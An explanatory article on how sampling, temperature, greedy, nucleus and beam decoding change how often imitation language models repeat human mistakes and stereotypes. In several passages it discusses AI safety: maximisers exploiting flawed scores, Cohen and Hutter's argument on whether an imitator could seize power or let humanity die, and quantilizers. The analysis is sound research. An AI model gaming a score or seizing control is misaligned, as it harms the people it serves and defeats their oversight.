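# How Greedy, Beam and Low-Temperature Decoding Change What Imitation Models Copy from People

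## How an imitation model is trained and how it produces output

An imitation model learns to predict what people do or write next. The best-known examples are language models, the systems underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are first trained to continue human text. The model computes how probable each possible next word is, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to choose the words. One common decoding procedure picks each word with the probability the model gives it. Most others favour the more probable words, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. How strongly a procedure favours probable words affects how much of human behaviour, including mistakes and stereotypes, appears in the output.

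Suppose "The nurse said that" occurs 100 times in a model's training text. The next word is "she" 50 times, "he" 20 times, "they" 15 times, "the" 10 times and "been", a typing error, 5 times. A good imitation model learns to give each word a probability close to its frequency, such as about 50% for "she" and 5% for "been".

Those numbers are invented, but real models show the same kind of skew. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured it in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%, with the remainder spread over the rest of its vocabulary. They also checked that the skew came from training rather than the network's design. In 2,873 prompts about professions, they replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever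 went against the stereotype, and measured how much the odds between the two pronouns changed. In the small version of GPT-2, the odds changed by a factor of more than 100 on average. In a copy with random, untrained parameters, they barely changed.

### Tokens and maximum likelihood

Language models work with tokens, which are chunks of text. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into pieces. The usual way to build the list of tokens is byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) explain in *Large Language Models* with a toy alphabet. In the string "abcababc", the most frequent neighbouring pair is "ab". Replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", and replacing that with e gives "ede". The same procedure, run on a large body of English, yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Treating each word as one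 token does no harm in the nurse example.

Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human text in the training set as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. The training program does this by minimising a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token that a person wrote.

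This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the human frequencies. On the hundred nurse sentences, a model that matches them exactly has an average loss of 1.33 (in natural logarithms). A model that puts 96% on "she" and 1% on each of the other words has a lower loss on the fifty sentences that continue with "she" but a much higher loss on the other fifty, so its average loss is 2.32. If the model's probability for "he" is zero, the loss is infinite, because twenty of the sentences contain it.

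If training instead counted only how often the model's top guess was right, both of those models would score 50 out of 100, and training would not push the model to get the proportions right for guesses below the top one. The likelihood also has no term for whether a sentence is true, or fair to nurses. Aboulalaâ (2026) writes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that high probability means "typical, not correct".

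"Imitation" is also the technical term for this kind of training. In behaviour cloning, a standard method of imitation learning, engineers record what an expert did in each situation and train a model to predict the action from the situation. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that maximum-likelihood training of a language model is the same procedure. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the two losses differ only by a constant.

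### From probabilities to words

Arora and colleagues represent generated text as the result of applying a decoding algorithm to a trained model, with a separate symbol for each. Somebody chooses the decoding algorithm after training, and the same model produces different text with a different algorithm. For this reason, Aboulalaâ objects to the common phrase "predict the next best word". The model assigns a probability to every word but does not select a best one.

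Aboulalaâ's picture of decoding is a line of length 1, cut into pieces, with one piece per word and each piece as long as the word's probability. Plain sampling throws a dart at the line, uniformly at random, and outputs the word it hits. Then the model computes new probabilities for the next position, with the chosen word now part of the text, and the dart flies again. Most other methods resize the pieces before the throw. Here is what they do to the nurse example, in per cent:

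| Method | she | he | they | the | been |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 76.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 58.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.6 | 21.1 | 15.8 | 10.5 | 0 |

**Temperature**, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

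p_T(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2. Squaring the five probabilities gives 0.25, 0.04, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.325. Dividing each square by that sum gives the second row of the table. At T = 0.2 the share of "she" is 98.7%. T = 1 is plain sampling because it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Baptista and colleagues note that the user sets the temperature; the model does not normally learn it.

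**Greedy decoding** always picks the most probable option at each step, called the mode of that step's distribution, without any random draw. Temperature sampling approaches the same behavior as T approaches 0.

**Truncation** removes the least likely words and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words, three in this example. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, "she", "he" and "they" add up to only 85%, which is less than p, so nucleus sampling also keeps "the" and removes only "been". The size of the set therefore varies with the context. After "The capital of France is", one or two words may be enough, while a fixed k of 40 would include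 dozens of implausible ones. After "The story begins with", the same k might exclude good continuations. Users often combine truncation with a temperature.

**Beam search** looks for a probable whole sequence. It keeps several partial outputs, extends each by one token, and keeps the most probable results. With two partial outputs, the first step keeps "she" (0.50) and "he" (0.20). Suppose "was" is the most probable next word after both, with probability 0.30 after "she" and 0.80 after "he". Then "she was" has probability 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 and "he was" has 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Beam search outputs "he was", while greedy decoding outputs "she was" because it kept only "she" after the first step. Here beam search has found the true mode of the two-word continuations, since nothing that starts with "they" can exceed 0.15. In general it only approximates the mode, because the number of possible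 sequences grows exponentially with length and checking them all is infeasible.

Sharpening means any change that moves probability from less likely options to more likely ones. Every row of the table after the first is an example, though nucleus sampling at 0.9 barely changes the proportions, while greedy decoding eliminates them by always choosing the most likely option.

### Why people sharpen

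People use other decoding methods even though plain sampling reproduces what the model learned. The oldest complaint against plain sampling is that it produces strange text. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and plain sampling soon produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a garbled quotation about lunch. They blamed what they called the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together get too much probability.

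The training loss helps to explain why the tail exists. The loss becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something a person wrote, but the average loss rises by only about 0.03 if the model spreads 3% of the probability over tokens that no one would write. Aboulalaâ calculates that, with 3% of the probability in the tail, the chance of generating a 500-token passage without drawing from it is 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. One bad token can also spoil what comes after it, because the model conditions on everything already in the text. Some truncation therefore arguably makes the output more like human writing, since it removes words that people don't use and to which the model gives too much probability.

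People also choose greedy decoding and beam search for repeatability. Both return the same output for the same input, at least in theory. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the drafting of formal documents as a case where varying output could cause confusion or errors. Repeatability is also useful in testing models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) specifies greedy decoding for its measurements because the task has exactly one correct answer, so sampling would add variance and no information. In practice, commercial services still give varying answers at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the same warning and advises a temperature near 0 for analytical or multiple-choice work and near 1 for creative writing.

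That advice reflects the belief that sharpening raises scores wherever there is one right answer. The reasoning is that if a model gives the right answer a 60% probability, sampling picks it 60% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks it. The gain is sometimes large. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether models can write out nested expressions and recover them exactly. Phi-4 got 35.7% right under greedy decoding and 13.9% at temperature 1. The drop was largest for deeply nested expressions, from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on shallow ones stayed between 53% and 63%. This is roughly what one would expect if every extra step adds another chance of a stray token.

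Greedy decoding doesn't outperform plain sampling on every model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) compared decoding methods on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.0% with greedy decoding and 39.7% with plain sampling. Qwen3-4B scored about the same with either method (61.6% greedy, 62.5% sampling), and Gemma-3-12B did better with plain sampling, 66.7% against 61.0%. The comparison used only fifty questions, all about business, so Gemma's gap of about six points is weak evidence. Llama's 14-point gap is harder to dismiss, and part of it seems to come from the stray-token problem. The share of Llama's answers that ran into the length limit doubled from 11% at temperature 0.7 to 22% at temperature 1.

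These models are also no longer pure imitators, because their developers gave them further training after the imitation stage, called post-training, to make them follow instructions. The older *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) includes results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before post-training. Deterministic methods such as greedy decoding and beam search generally beat sampling on coding, mathematics, summarisation, translation and commonsense questions, but did clearly worse on open-ended text, such as continuing a news article or a book.

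These motives all treat the less probable options as noise. That is fair for "been", but one writer in five wrote "he" after "The nurse said that", and most of the methods in the table can distinguish a typing slip from a minority habit only by its probability. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a continuation that is right in 45% of contexts. A model that always writes it over-represents it, when writing it 45% of the time would be correct.

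The same arithmetic applies when the common continuation is a mistake or a stereotype. Maximum likelihood training pushes the model's probabilities toward the rates at which people make these errors, and plain sampling carries those probabilities over into the output. But according to La Rosa, default temperatures usually run from 0.6 to 1.0, and deployed systems often add truncation. Their output may therefore not match human frequencies, even if the model has learned them.

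## Why plain sampling keeps human errors at their original rate

If an imitation model has learned human frequencies, plain sampling makes it repeat each mistake about as often as people do. In the nurse example, it writes "been" 5% of the time because 5% of the writers did. People who favour imitation as a route to safe AI count this as an advantage. The usual alternative is a system that maximises some measure of what people want, and it can turn a rare flaw in that measure into something it does every time.

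### Copying people and maximising a score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose developers train a program on human ratings and use it to score a thousand candidate answers to a question. It scores 999 of them sensibly, with 9 out of 10 for the best, but gives 10 to the remaining answer, which is confident nonsense. A system that always outputs the top-scoring answer then outputs nonsense every time, even though the program is wrong about only one answer in a thousand. If one person in a thousand would have written the nonsense answer, a system that copies people by plain sampling writes it one time in a thousand.

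In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn as much reward as it can. Even if the reward only rarely differs from what the designers want, the resulting behaviour can be very bad. Developers commonly respond by penalising the system for behaving differently from an imitation model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable for an advanced system when the imitation model is a Bayesian predictor, although today's systems are too weak to show this failure exactly.

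Under plain sampling, an imitation model has no score to exploit. If it is slightly wrong about people, it behaves slightly unlike them, whereas a maximiser with a slightly wrong measure can end up a long way from anything a person would do. (Quantilizers, which sample from the best-scoring part of human behaviour, are a compromise between the two.)

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this kind of reasoning to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they did. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so they conclude that such an imitator would very likely not do this.

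Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers six arguments to the contrary. One, which they trace to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". A learner that prefers simple rules might therefore adopt the first and plan far better than any person, even seizing power. They reply that the rule has to fit all the data, and even very thorough people, such as researchers who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper, act nothing like a system that takes over the world to make sure it succeeds. A learner clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour.

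This claim is about extreme acts and does not cover everyday errors. A model that wrote "been" four times as often as people do would be a worse imitator, but it would not be doing anything extreme. To draw conclusions about error rates, we need a result about how closely the learned frequencies match the human ones.

### The behaviour-cloning guarantee

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove such a result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They define a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a trajectory as a complete record of situations and actions. For a language model, the policy is its next-token probabilities and a trajectory is a whole passage. The expert is whoever produced the training data, and may act at random and need not be skilled, so a population of writers with bad habits qualifies.

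Behaviour cloning with the log loss considers a class Π of candidate policies and picks the one that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. After n recorded trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D²(model, expert) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and D is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions over whole trajectories. Its square is

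D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

with the sum running over all possible trajectories x.

Minimising the loss token by token amounts to maximum likelihood on whole passages, so the proof can use classical theorems about how fast maximum likelihood converges.

The formula does not include the length of the passage. Older analyses of behaviour cloning counted how often the model's action differed from the expert's, and found that the model's shortfall from the expert could grow with the square of the number of steps, because one mistake can lead the model into situations the expert never met. But when Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the number of steps. Their results on language generation were similar but less clear.

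The total variation distance is closer to an error rate than the Hellinger distance D is, because it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is never larger than D, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Suppose D is 0.01 and 5% of human passages contain a particular mistake. Then between 4% and 6% of the model's passages contain it.

The formula bounds D², so reducing D by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many trajectories. With a million candidate policies and δ at 1%, it takes about 370,000 trajectories to bring D² down to 0.0001, and therefore D to 0.01.

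Total variation is a blunt tool for rare events. A margin of one percentage point would allow a one-in-a-thousand mistake to become eleven times as common. The Hellinger distance gives a tighter limit, because the square roots of an event's two probabilities can differ by at most D. With D at 0.01, the limits are roughly:

| Human passages with the error | Model passages, by total variation | Model passages, by Hellinger distance |
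|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% to 6% | 4.6% to 5.5% |
| 0.1% | 0% to 1.1% | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 0% | 0% to 1% | 0% to 0.01% |

The last row shows that something people never do can appear in at most one model passage in 10,000. This is a modest numerical bound related to Cohen and Hutter's argument.

The guarantee covers people's mistakes along with their skills. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how to learn the skills alone. In their model, noise replaces each of a clean expert's actions with probability η. Ordinary behaviour cloning on such data is guaranteed only to come close to the noisy expert. In the worst case, recovering the clean expert may take around (1 − η)^−(H+2) times as many recorded demonstrations, where H is the number of steps, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. At 5% noise per step, that factor is about 190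 for 100 steps and 150 billion for 500.

In one experiment, Sriraman and colleagues used an expert that added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps, and was almost always right. They then corrupted each token with a probability of 20%, and after the first corrupted token they corrupted all the rest. This left only about one 31-token demonstration in a thousand intact. Behaviour cloning on this data learned nothing useful, even after more than a million interactions with the expert.

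### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that the expert's policy is one of the candidates in Π, which is doubtful when the expert is a large population of people. Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that when a system cannot match people exactly, the outcome depends on how it approximates them. A model too small to distinguish nurses from other professions might use the average pronoun frequencies for all of them. It would then understate the stereotype about nurses and give some other profession a skew that the writers it imitates never showed.

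The data requirement is also demanding. A network with a billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. If each setting counts as a candidate policy, the formula requires more than 200 trillion passages to bring D down to 0.01. Real networks learn from far fewer, so the bound is loose. But since nobody has that many passages, the theorem alone cannot guarantee that a large language model closely matches human text, and someone has to measure how well it does.

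In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the average loss on human text with the average entropy for nineteen models, mostly without post-training, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Entropy here is the same quantity as loss, but computed on text the model generates. The two averages are equal for a perfect copy. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions from a 128-token opening, for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss stayed flat or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end, while the entropy kept rising.

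In their explanation, a model occasionally generates a token that appeared only once in its training data. It then has to continue from a context for which it has little training data, which makes it more likely to go wrong again. If the frequency of the token ranked i-th is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of generating such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times more data cuts the chance to a tenth. For prose, α is close to 1, so the chance hardly falls at all.

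The measurements are roughly consistent with this. Cao and colleagues found that larger models drifted somewhat less than smaller ones on code, but almost as much on prose. At a typical rate for prose, cutting the mismatch by a factor of ten would take ten billion times more data. These results show that plain sampling from a real model moves away from human writing as the text gets longer. They measure entropy and don't count typing errors or stereotypes, so they don't show which mistakes become more common.

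A guarantee that doesn't depend on length applies only once the model is close to people on whole passages, which is much harder than being close on single tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) measures a model's error by its KL divergence from human text, the part of its loss that better learning could remove. If the error averages ε per token, it can reach T × ε over T tokens. The paper's worst-case bound on the entropy mismatch becomes uninformative even when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

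Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01 over 1,000 tokens only if the divergence is at most 0.0000002 per token. The model in the earlier example, which puts 3% of its probability on tokens no one would write, is within a few percentage points of people on the next word but still goes wrong in almost every 500-token passage. The claim that sampling keeps errors at their original rate is therefore much safer for a word or a short answer than for an essay. Even in an essay, a particular error may keep its human rate, because a large distance allows that rate to change but doesn't require it to.

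The guarantee also assumes that the model meets the same mix of starting situations as the people it learned from. A chatbot's users may break this assumption by asking for things that hardly anyone in the training data wrote about. The assumption also gives critics an objection to the argument about extinction. No one has had the power to take over the world, so an imitator that somehow acquired it would have no data on what people would do with it.

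In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator asks for help in unfamiliar situations. It keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If three models put an action at 30%, 20% and 50%, the imitator takes it 20% of the time. These minimum probabilities often add up to less than 100% across all actions, and the imitator hands the decision to the human with the remaining probability.

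In a simulated travel agency, where clients quit if the recommendations drift from their tastes, the imitator requested help about 490 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests become rarer over time, and that an event that is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts is also unlikely when the imitator does. They too assume that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models. Their bound is most useful for disasters. Unlike their imitator, plain sampling from a language model never defers to a person.

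### Matching the words without the knowledge behind them

A model can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong far more often than the people who wrote its training data, because they had information it lacks.

Suppose a company's staff check their calendars before writing emails to announce meetings. They get the day right 95% of the time, and the meetings are spread evenly across the five weekdays. The training data contains the emails but not the calendars. After "The meeting is on", a good imitation model gives each weekday a 20% probability, matching how often it occurs in the emails. When the model announces an actual meeting without seeing the calendar, plain sampling picks a weekday at random, and the email states it as flatly as the staff did. The model is therefore wrong 80% of the time, compared with 5% for the staff, even though every word has the right frequency.

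In symbols, if h is what the writer had seen and x is the text, then

P(x) = Σ P(h) P(x | h)

where the sum runs over everything the writer might have seen. Sampling x from the left-hand side gives the same results as drawing an h at random and then writing like someone who had really seen it. The model in effect invents an observation and then writes with the confidence of a person who had made it. It does write "let me check the calendar", but only as often as the staff did, and they rarely needed to.

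A model can also differ in skill from the people it copies. A model that copies how often people use a calculator will use it too seldom if it is worse than they are at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better. Sriraman and colleagues mention that in robotics, a human demonstrator may have more sensory input than the robot learning from them.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it would still lack the calendars. Rewarding the model for being right would encourage it to ask or express doubt, but it would also reintroduce a score that the model could learn to exploit.

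Plain sampling keeps only some human errors at their original rate. A model is calibrated if it produces each kind of output as often as that output occurs in the human data. A calibrated model keeps the human rate of errors that are visible in the text, such as a misspelling, a stereotyped pronoun or a common fallacy. It keeps the human rate of false statements only where it has as much information as the writers had.

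### Sampling from the policy that training produced

The guarantee applies to the learned policy, and a decoding method that changes the probabilities results in a different policy. Sriraman and colleagues separate the two in their own method, training the policy at temperature 1 but generating text greedily, as they expect users to do.

If a model has learned the nurse frequencies perfectly, the total variation distance between its next-word distribution and the writers' is zero under plain sampling, 0.27 at temperature 0.5, and 0.50 under greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 removes only the word "been", which has a share of 0.05, so the distance is 0.05. More training data cannot reduce any of these distances, because the model already matches the writers' frequencies before decoding changes them.

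The effect is larger for whole passages. Greedy decoding always returns the same text for a given prompt, so its distance from human writers is 1 minus the probability that a person would have written exactly that text. That distance is usually close to 1 for anything longer than a few words.

The distance does not indicate whether a given error becomes rarer or more frequent. A temperature of 0.5 makes the typing error rarer, but it would have made the error more frequent if the error had been the most common word.

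## How low temperature and greedy decoding turn a majority choice into a constant one

Whether sharpening makes a mistake more or less frequent depends on how common the mistake is compared with the alternatives. The rescaling step in the temperature formula divides every probability by the same number, which cancels out in a comparison of two options, a and b:

p_T(a) / p_T(b) = (p(a) / p(b))^(1/T)

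Temperature therefore raises the odds between any two options to the power 1/T, whatever the other options are.

Take a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Suppose that 60% of the people in a model's training data wrote "10" and 40% wrote "5". The odds in favour of the mistake are 60/40, or 1.5. At T = 0.5 they become 1.5² = 2.25, which is a share of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. Here is the share of the more common answer for this split and two others, in per cent:

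| Method | 51/49 split | 60/40 split | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 51 | 60 | 90 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 51.4 | 64.1 | 95.8 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 52.0 | 69.2 | 98.8 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 55.0 | 88.4 | over 99.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A temperature of 0.7 changes the 60/40 split only slightly and hardly affects the near-tie. Greedy decoding always picks the majority choice in all three splits, so it makes a 51% mistake constant. If slightly different training data had put that mistake at 49%, greedy decoding would have removed it entirely.

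*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares language models with the participants in Schweitzer and Cachon's classic experiment, in which people chose how much stock to order before knowing the demand. People's orders covered a wide range with few gaps, while the models' orders clustered on a few quantities. Raising the temperature spread out the models' orders and brought them closer to the human ones.

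Greedy and low-temperature decoding can favor an answer that fewer than half of people gave, even when most people meant something else. Suppose people say whether they would recommend a film, and 40% write "Yes", 25% "No", 20% "Not really" and 15% "I doubt it". Although 60% would not recommend it, greedy decoding always writes "Yes", and a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Yes" to 56%. Decoding compares pieces of text, so an opinion that people word in several ways can lose to a less popular one that they always word the same way.

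### Rare choices become rarer

Suppose one person in 1,000 would answer a rude email with a threat, and the other 999 would all send the same polite reply. The probability of a threat falls to about one in 19,000 at T = 0.7 and about one in a million at T = 0.5. Under greedy decoding, the threat never occurs.

The size of the drop depends on how the other replies are distributed. If the 999 polite people split evenly among ten different replies, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the threat's probability only to about one in 100,000, because each of the ten is less common than the single polite reply was.

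Lowering the temperature can raise or lower the share of an option that is neither rare nor the most common. A moderate temperature can therefore make a mistake more frequent even when the right answer is the most common one. At T = 0.5, an option with probability p gets a share of p² / Σp², so it gains only if p is greater than Σp². Suppose 40% of people give the right answer to a question, 35% make the same mistake, and the remaining 25% give 25 different answers, each equally common. Σp² is then 0.285, so the right answer rises to 56% and the mistake to 43%. At T = 0.2 the mistake falls to 34%, and greedy decoding eliminates it.

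People make two safety claims about imitation. One is that an imitator will almost never do what people almost never do, which is the basis of Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction. The other is that an imitator makes ordinary mistakes only as often as people do. Under plain sampling, both claims follow from the model matching human frequencies. Sharpening a single choice strengthens the first claim but makes the second unreliable. A developer who runs an imitation model at a temperature of 0.2 can still argue that it will rarely send threats because people rarely do, but can no longer assume that a mistake people make 60% of the time will appear in only 60% of the model's outputs.

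Even the first claim depends on the model's probabilities being roughly right. In an unfamiliar situation, a model might wrongly give its highest probability to something people would rarely do, and greedy decoding would then do it every time.

### The same mistake in every copy

A person who is unsure of an answer can ask somebody else. If 60% of people get the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong, three people chosen at random are all wrong with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, at least one of them is right, and any disagreement is a sign that the answer needs checking. Three independent samples from a calibrated model have the same 22% chance of all being wrong. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance rises to 33%, and under greedy decoding it is 100%, so asking the model again, or asking a colleague who uses the same model, reveals nothing new.

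The same applies to estimates. If n people make errors of typical size σ (the standard deviation), and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and the average of 100 people's estimates has a hundredth of the variance of one person's estimate. If ρ is 0.2, the variance of the average can't fall below a fifth of one person's, however many people take part. Copies of one model that always give the same estimate have ρ = 1, so averaging their estimates doesn't reduce the variance.

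Real people's errors are not independent either. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined data on people who labelled photographs, people who judged the emotions in video clips, and people who forecast events. In the photograph data, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as if their errors had been independent. For the emotions and the forecasts, the figure was 2.7 times. Some photographs presumably mislead nearly everyone. Sampling from a calibrated model preserves this mix of near-unanimity on some items and disagreement on others, but greedy decoding removes the disagreement.

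Hedden and Raghavan make this point about human errors in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which defends algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a kind. They consider employers who all rank job candidates with the same software. Critics say that separate judgments are collectively more accurate. Hedden and Raghavan accept that they can be, but reply that hiring managers share biases too, for example in favour of attractive candidates and against foreign accents. They also argue that employers have a reason to look for information their competitors lack, which limits the damage from sharing software.

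Their third reply is that a single algorithm can combine many judgments. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking based on one noisy estimate of each candidate did worst. Separate rankings did better, and a shared ranking based on the average of all the separate estimates did best. This matters for greedy decoding because the mode of a calibrated model is also a kind of combined judgment, the most common answer among the people the model imitates. Always returning that answer filters out scattered errors, but if the most common answer is wrong, the model repeats the error every time. For numbers, it also discards much of the information an average would use. If many people guess a round 100 and the rest guess various figures around 150, greedy decoding returns 100.

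Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree with each other more than with the correct answers, especially if they are large or come from the same company. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote that includes weak models would probably score below the best model anyway, but the agreement on wrong options suggests that the models share misconceptions.

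In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events at a temperature of 0.1 and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The 0.77 is weak evidence that the models forecast alike, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random would have an error correlation of 0.75 on questions equally likely to turn out either way.

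A similar dispute concerns open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to the same prompts. On average, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight models, rather than the single model one would expect if each had its own style. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original work used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity, when any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. They found that some of the effect survived a stricter comparison, but leave open whether the hivemind is real.

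None of these studies isolates decoding as the cause, and a model can lack variety even under plain sampling. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) asked people and a model to interpret sentences with words such as "only". At a temperature of 1, the model gave nearly the same rating every time, and identical ratings for the sentences with "only", because its probabilities were already concentrated on one answer. The 60/40 example assumes that the model still has the human split, which may not be true after post-training.

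Copies of a model can still give different answers under greedy decoding, because users word their questions differently and the hardware adds small variations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of processors, or how many requests they handle together, can change a model's answers. Tiny rounding differences can switch an early token, which changes everything after it. But rounding can only switch tokens that are almost exactly tied, so it would not make the model solve the puzzle 40% of the time, as people did.

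### How much greedy decoding can amplify a choice

Greedy decoding raises the probability of the mode to 1, so it multiplies that probability by

1 / p(mode)

The factor is 1.67 for the 60% mistake and 2 for "she" in the nurse example. For a single choice among n options, the factor is at most n, because the most common option has a share of at least 1/n.

Over a sequence of choices, the amplification factors multiply. If a model makes 20 choices in a row and the most probable option has a probability of 0.5 each time, plain sampling picks that option all 20 times in about one in a million sequences. Greedy decoding does so every time, so the amplification factor is about a million. Lowering the temperature has a milder effect. With 20 choices split 60/40, the chance of getting the common option every time is about one in 27,000 under plain sampling, one in 1,600 at T = 0.5, and one in 12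 at T = 0.2.

Sharpening makes rare steps rarer, but it does not always suppress rare sequences, because a sequence can be rare even when every step in it is common. Greedy decoding can produce such a one-in-a-million sequence every time.

A system that always picks the highest-scoring action can also make a very rare human action certain. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers to limit this. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her idea, gives the example of a system that is meant to make money on the stock market and accidentally crashes it. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people consider normal, such as human behaviour, ranks the actions by a score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best-scoring 10% of human actions. With q = 1, it is a pure imitator, and as q approaches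 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

Carey (2019) explains why this is safer in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The quantilizer discards everything below the cut-off and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. It therefore takes no action more than 1/q times as often as people do. If human actions have an average hidden cost of k, which the score omits, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is therefore at most k/q.

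The same reasoning gives a worst case for greedy decoding. If human texts have an average hidden cost of one cent, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages at most ten cents. Greedy decoding over the 20 even choices has an amplification factor of about a million, so its one text could cost about $10,000 each time. This would happen only if that text accounted for all of the hidden cost in human texts, which is unlikely but possible.

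Nucleus sampling is close to a quantilizer that scores each token by its probability. It can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most 1/p, which is 1.11 at p = 0.9. This limit compounds with each token, so the probability of a 100-token passage can rise by a factor of up to about 38,000. A quantilizer that ranked whole passages would keep the limit at 1.11 for the entire passage.

That protection takes a lot of computation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the obvious way to build a quantilizer from a language model, which is to sample many outputs and return the best one. Reaching an amplification factor of a million this way takes about a million samples. Greedy decoding reaches the same factor in 20 steps, with no more computation than writing one answer. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, because any gain in power also weakens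 the guarantee.

Carey's experiments are consistent with this modest view. In three simulated games, the system trained to maximise a flawed score did badly on the true one. In one game, for example, the flawed score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games, but a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping game. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

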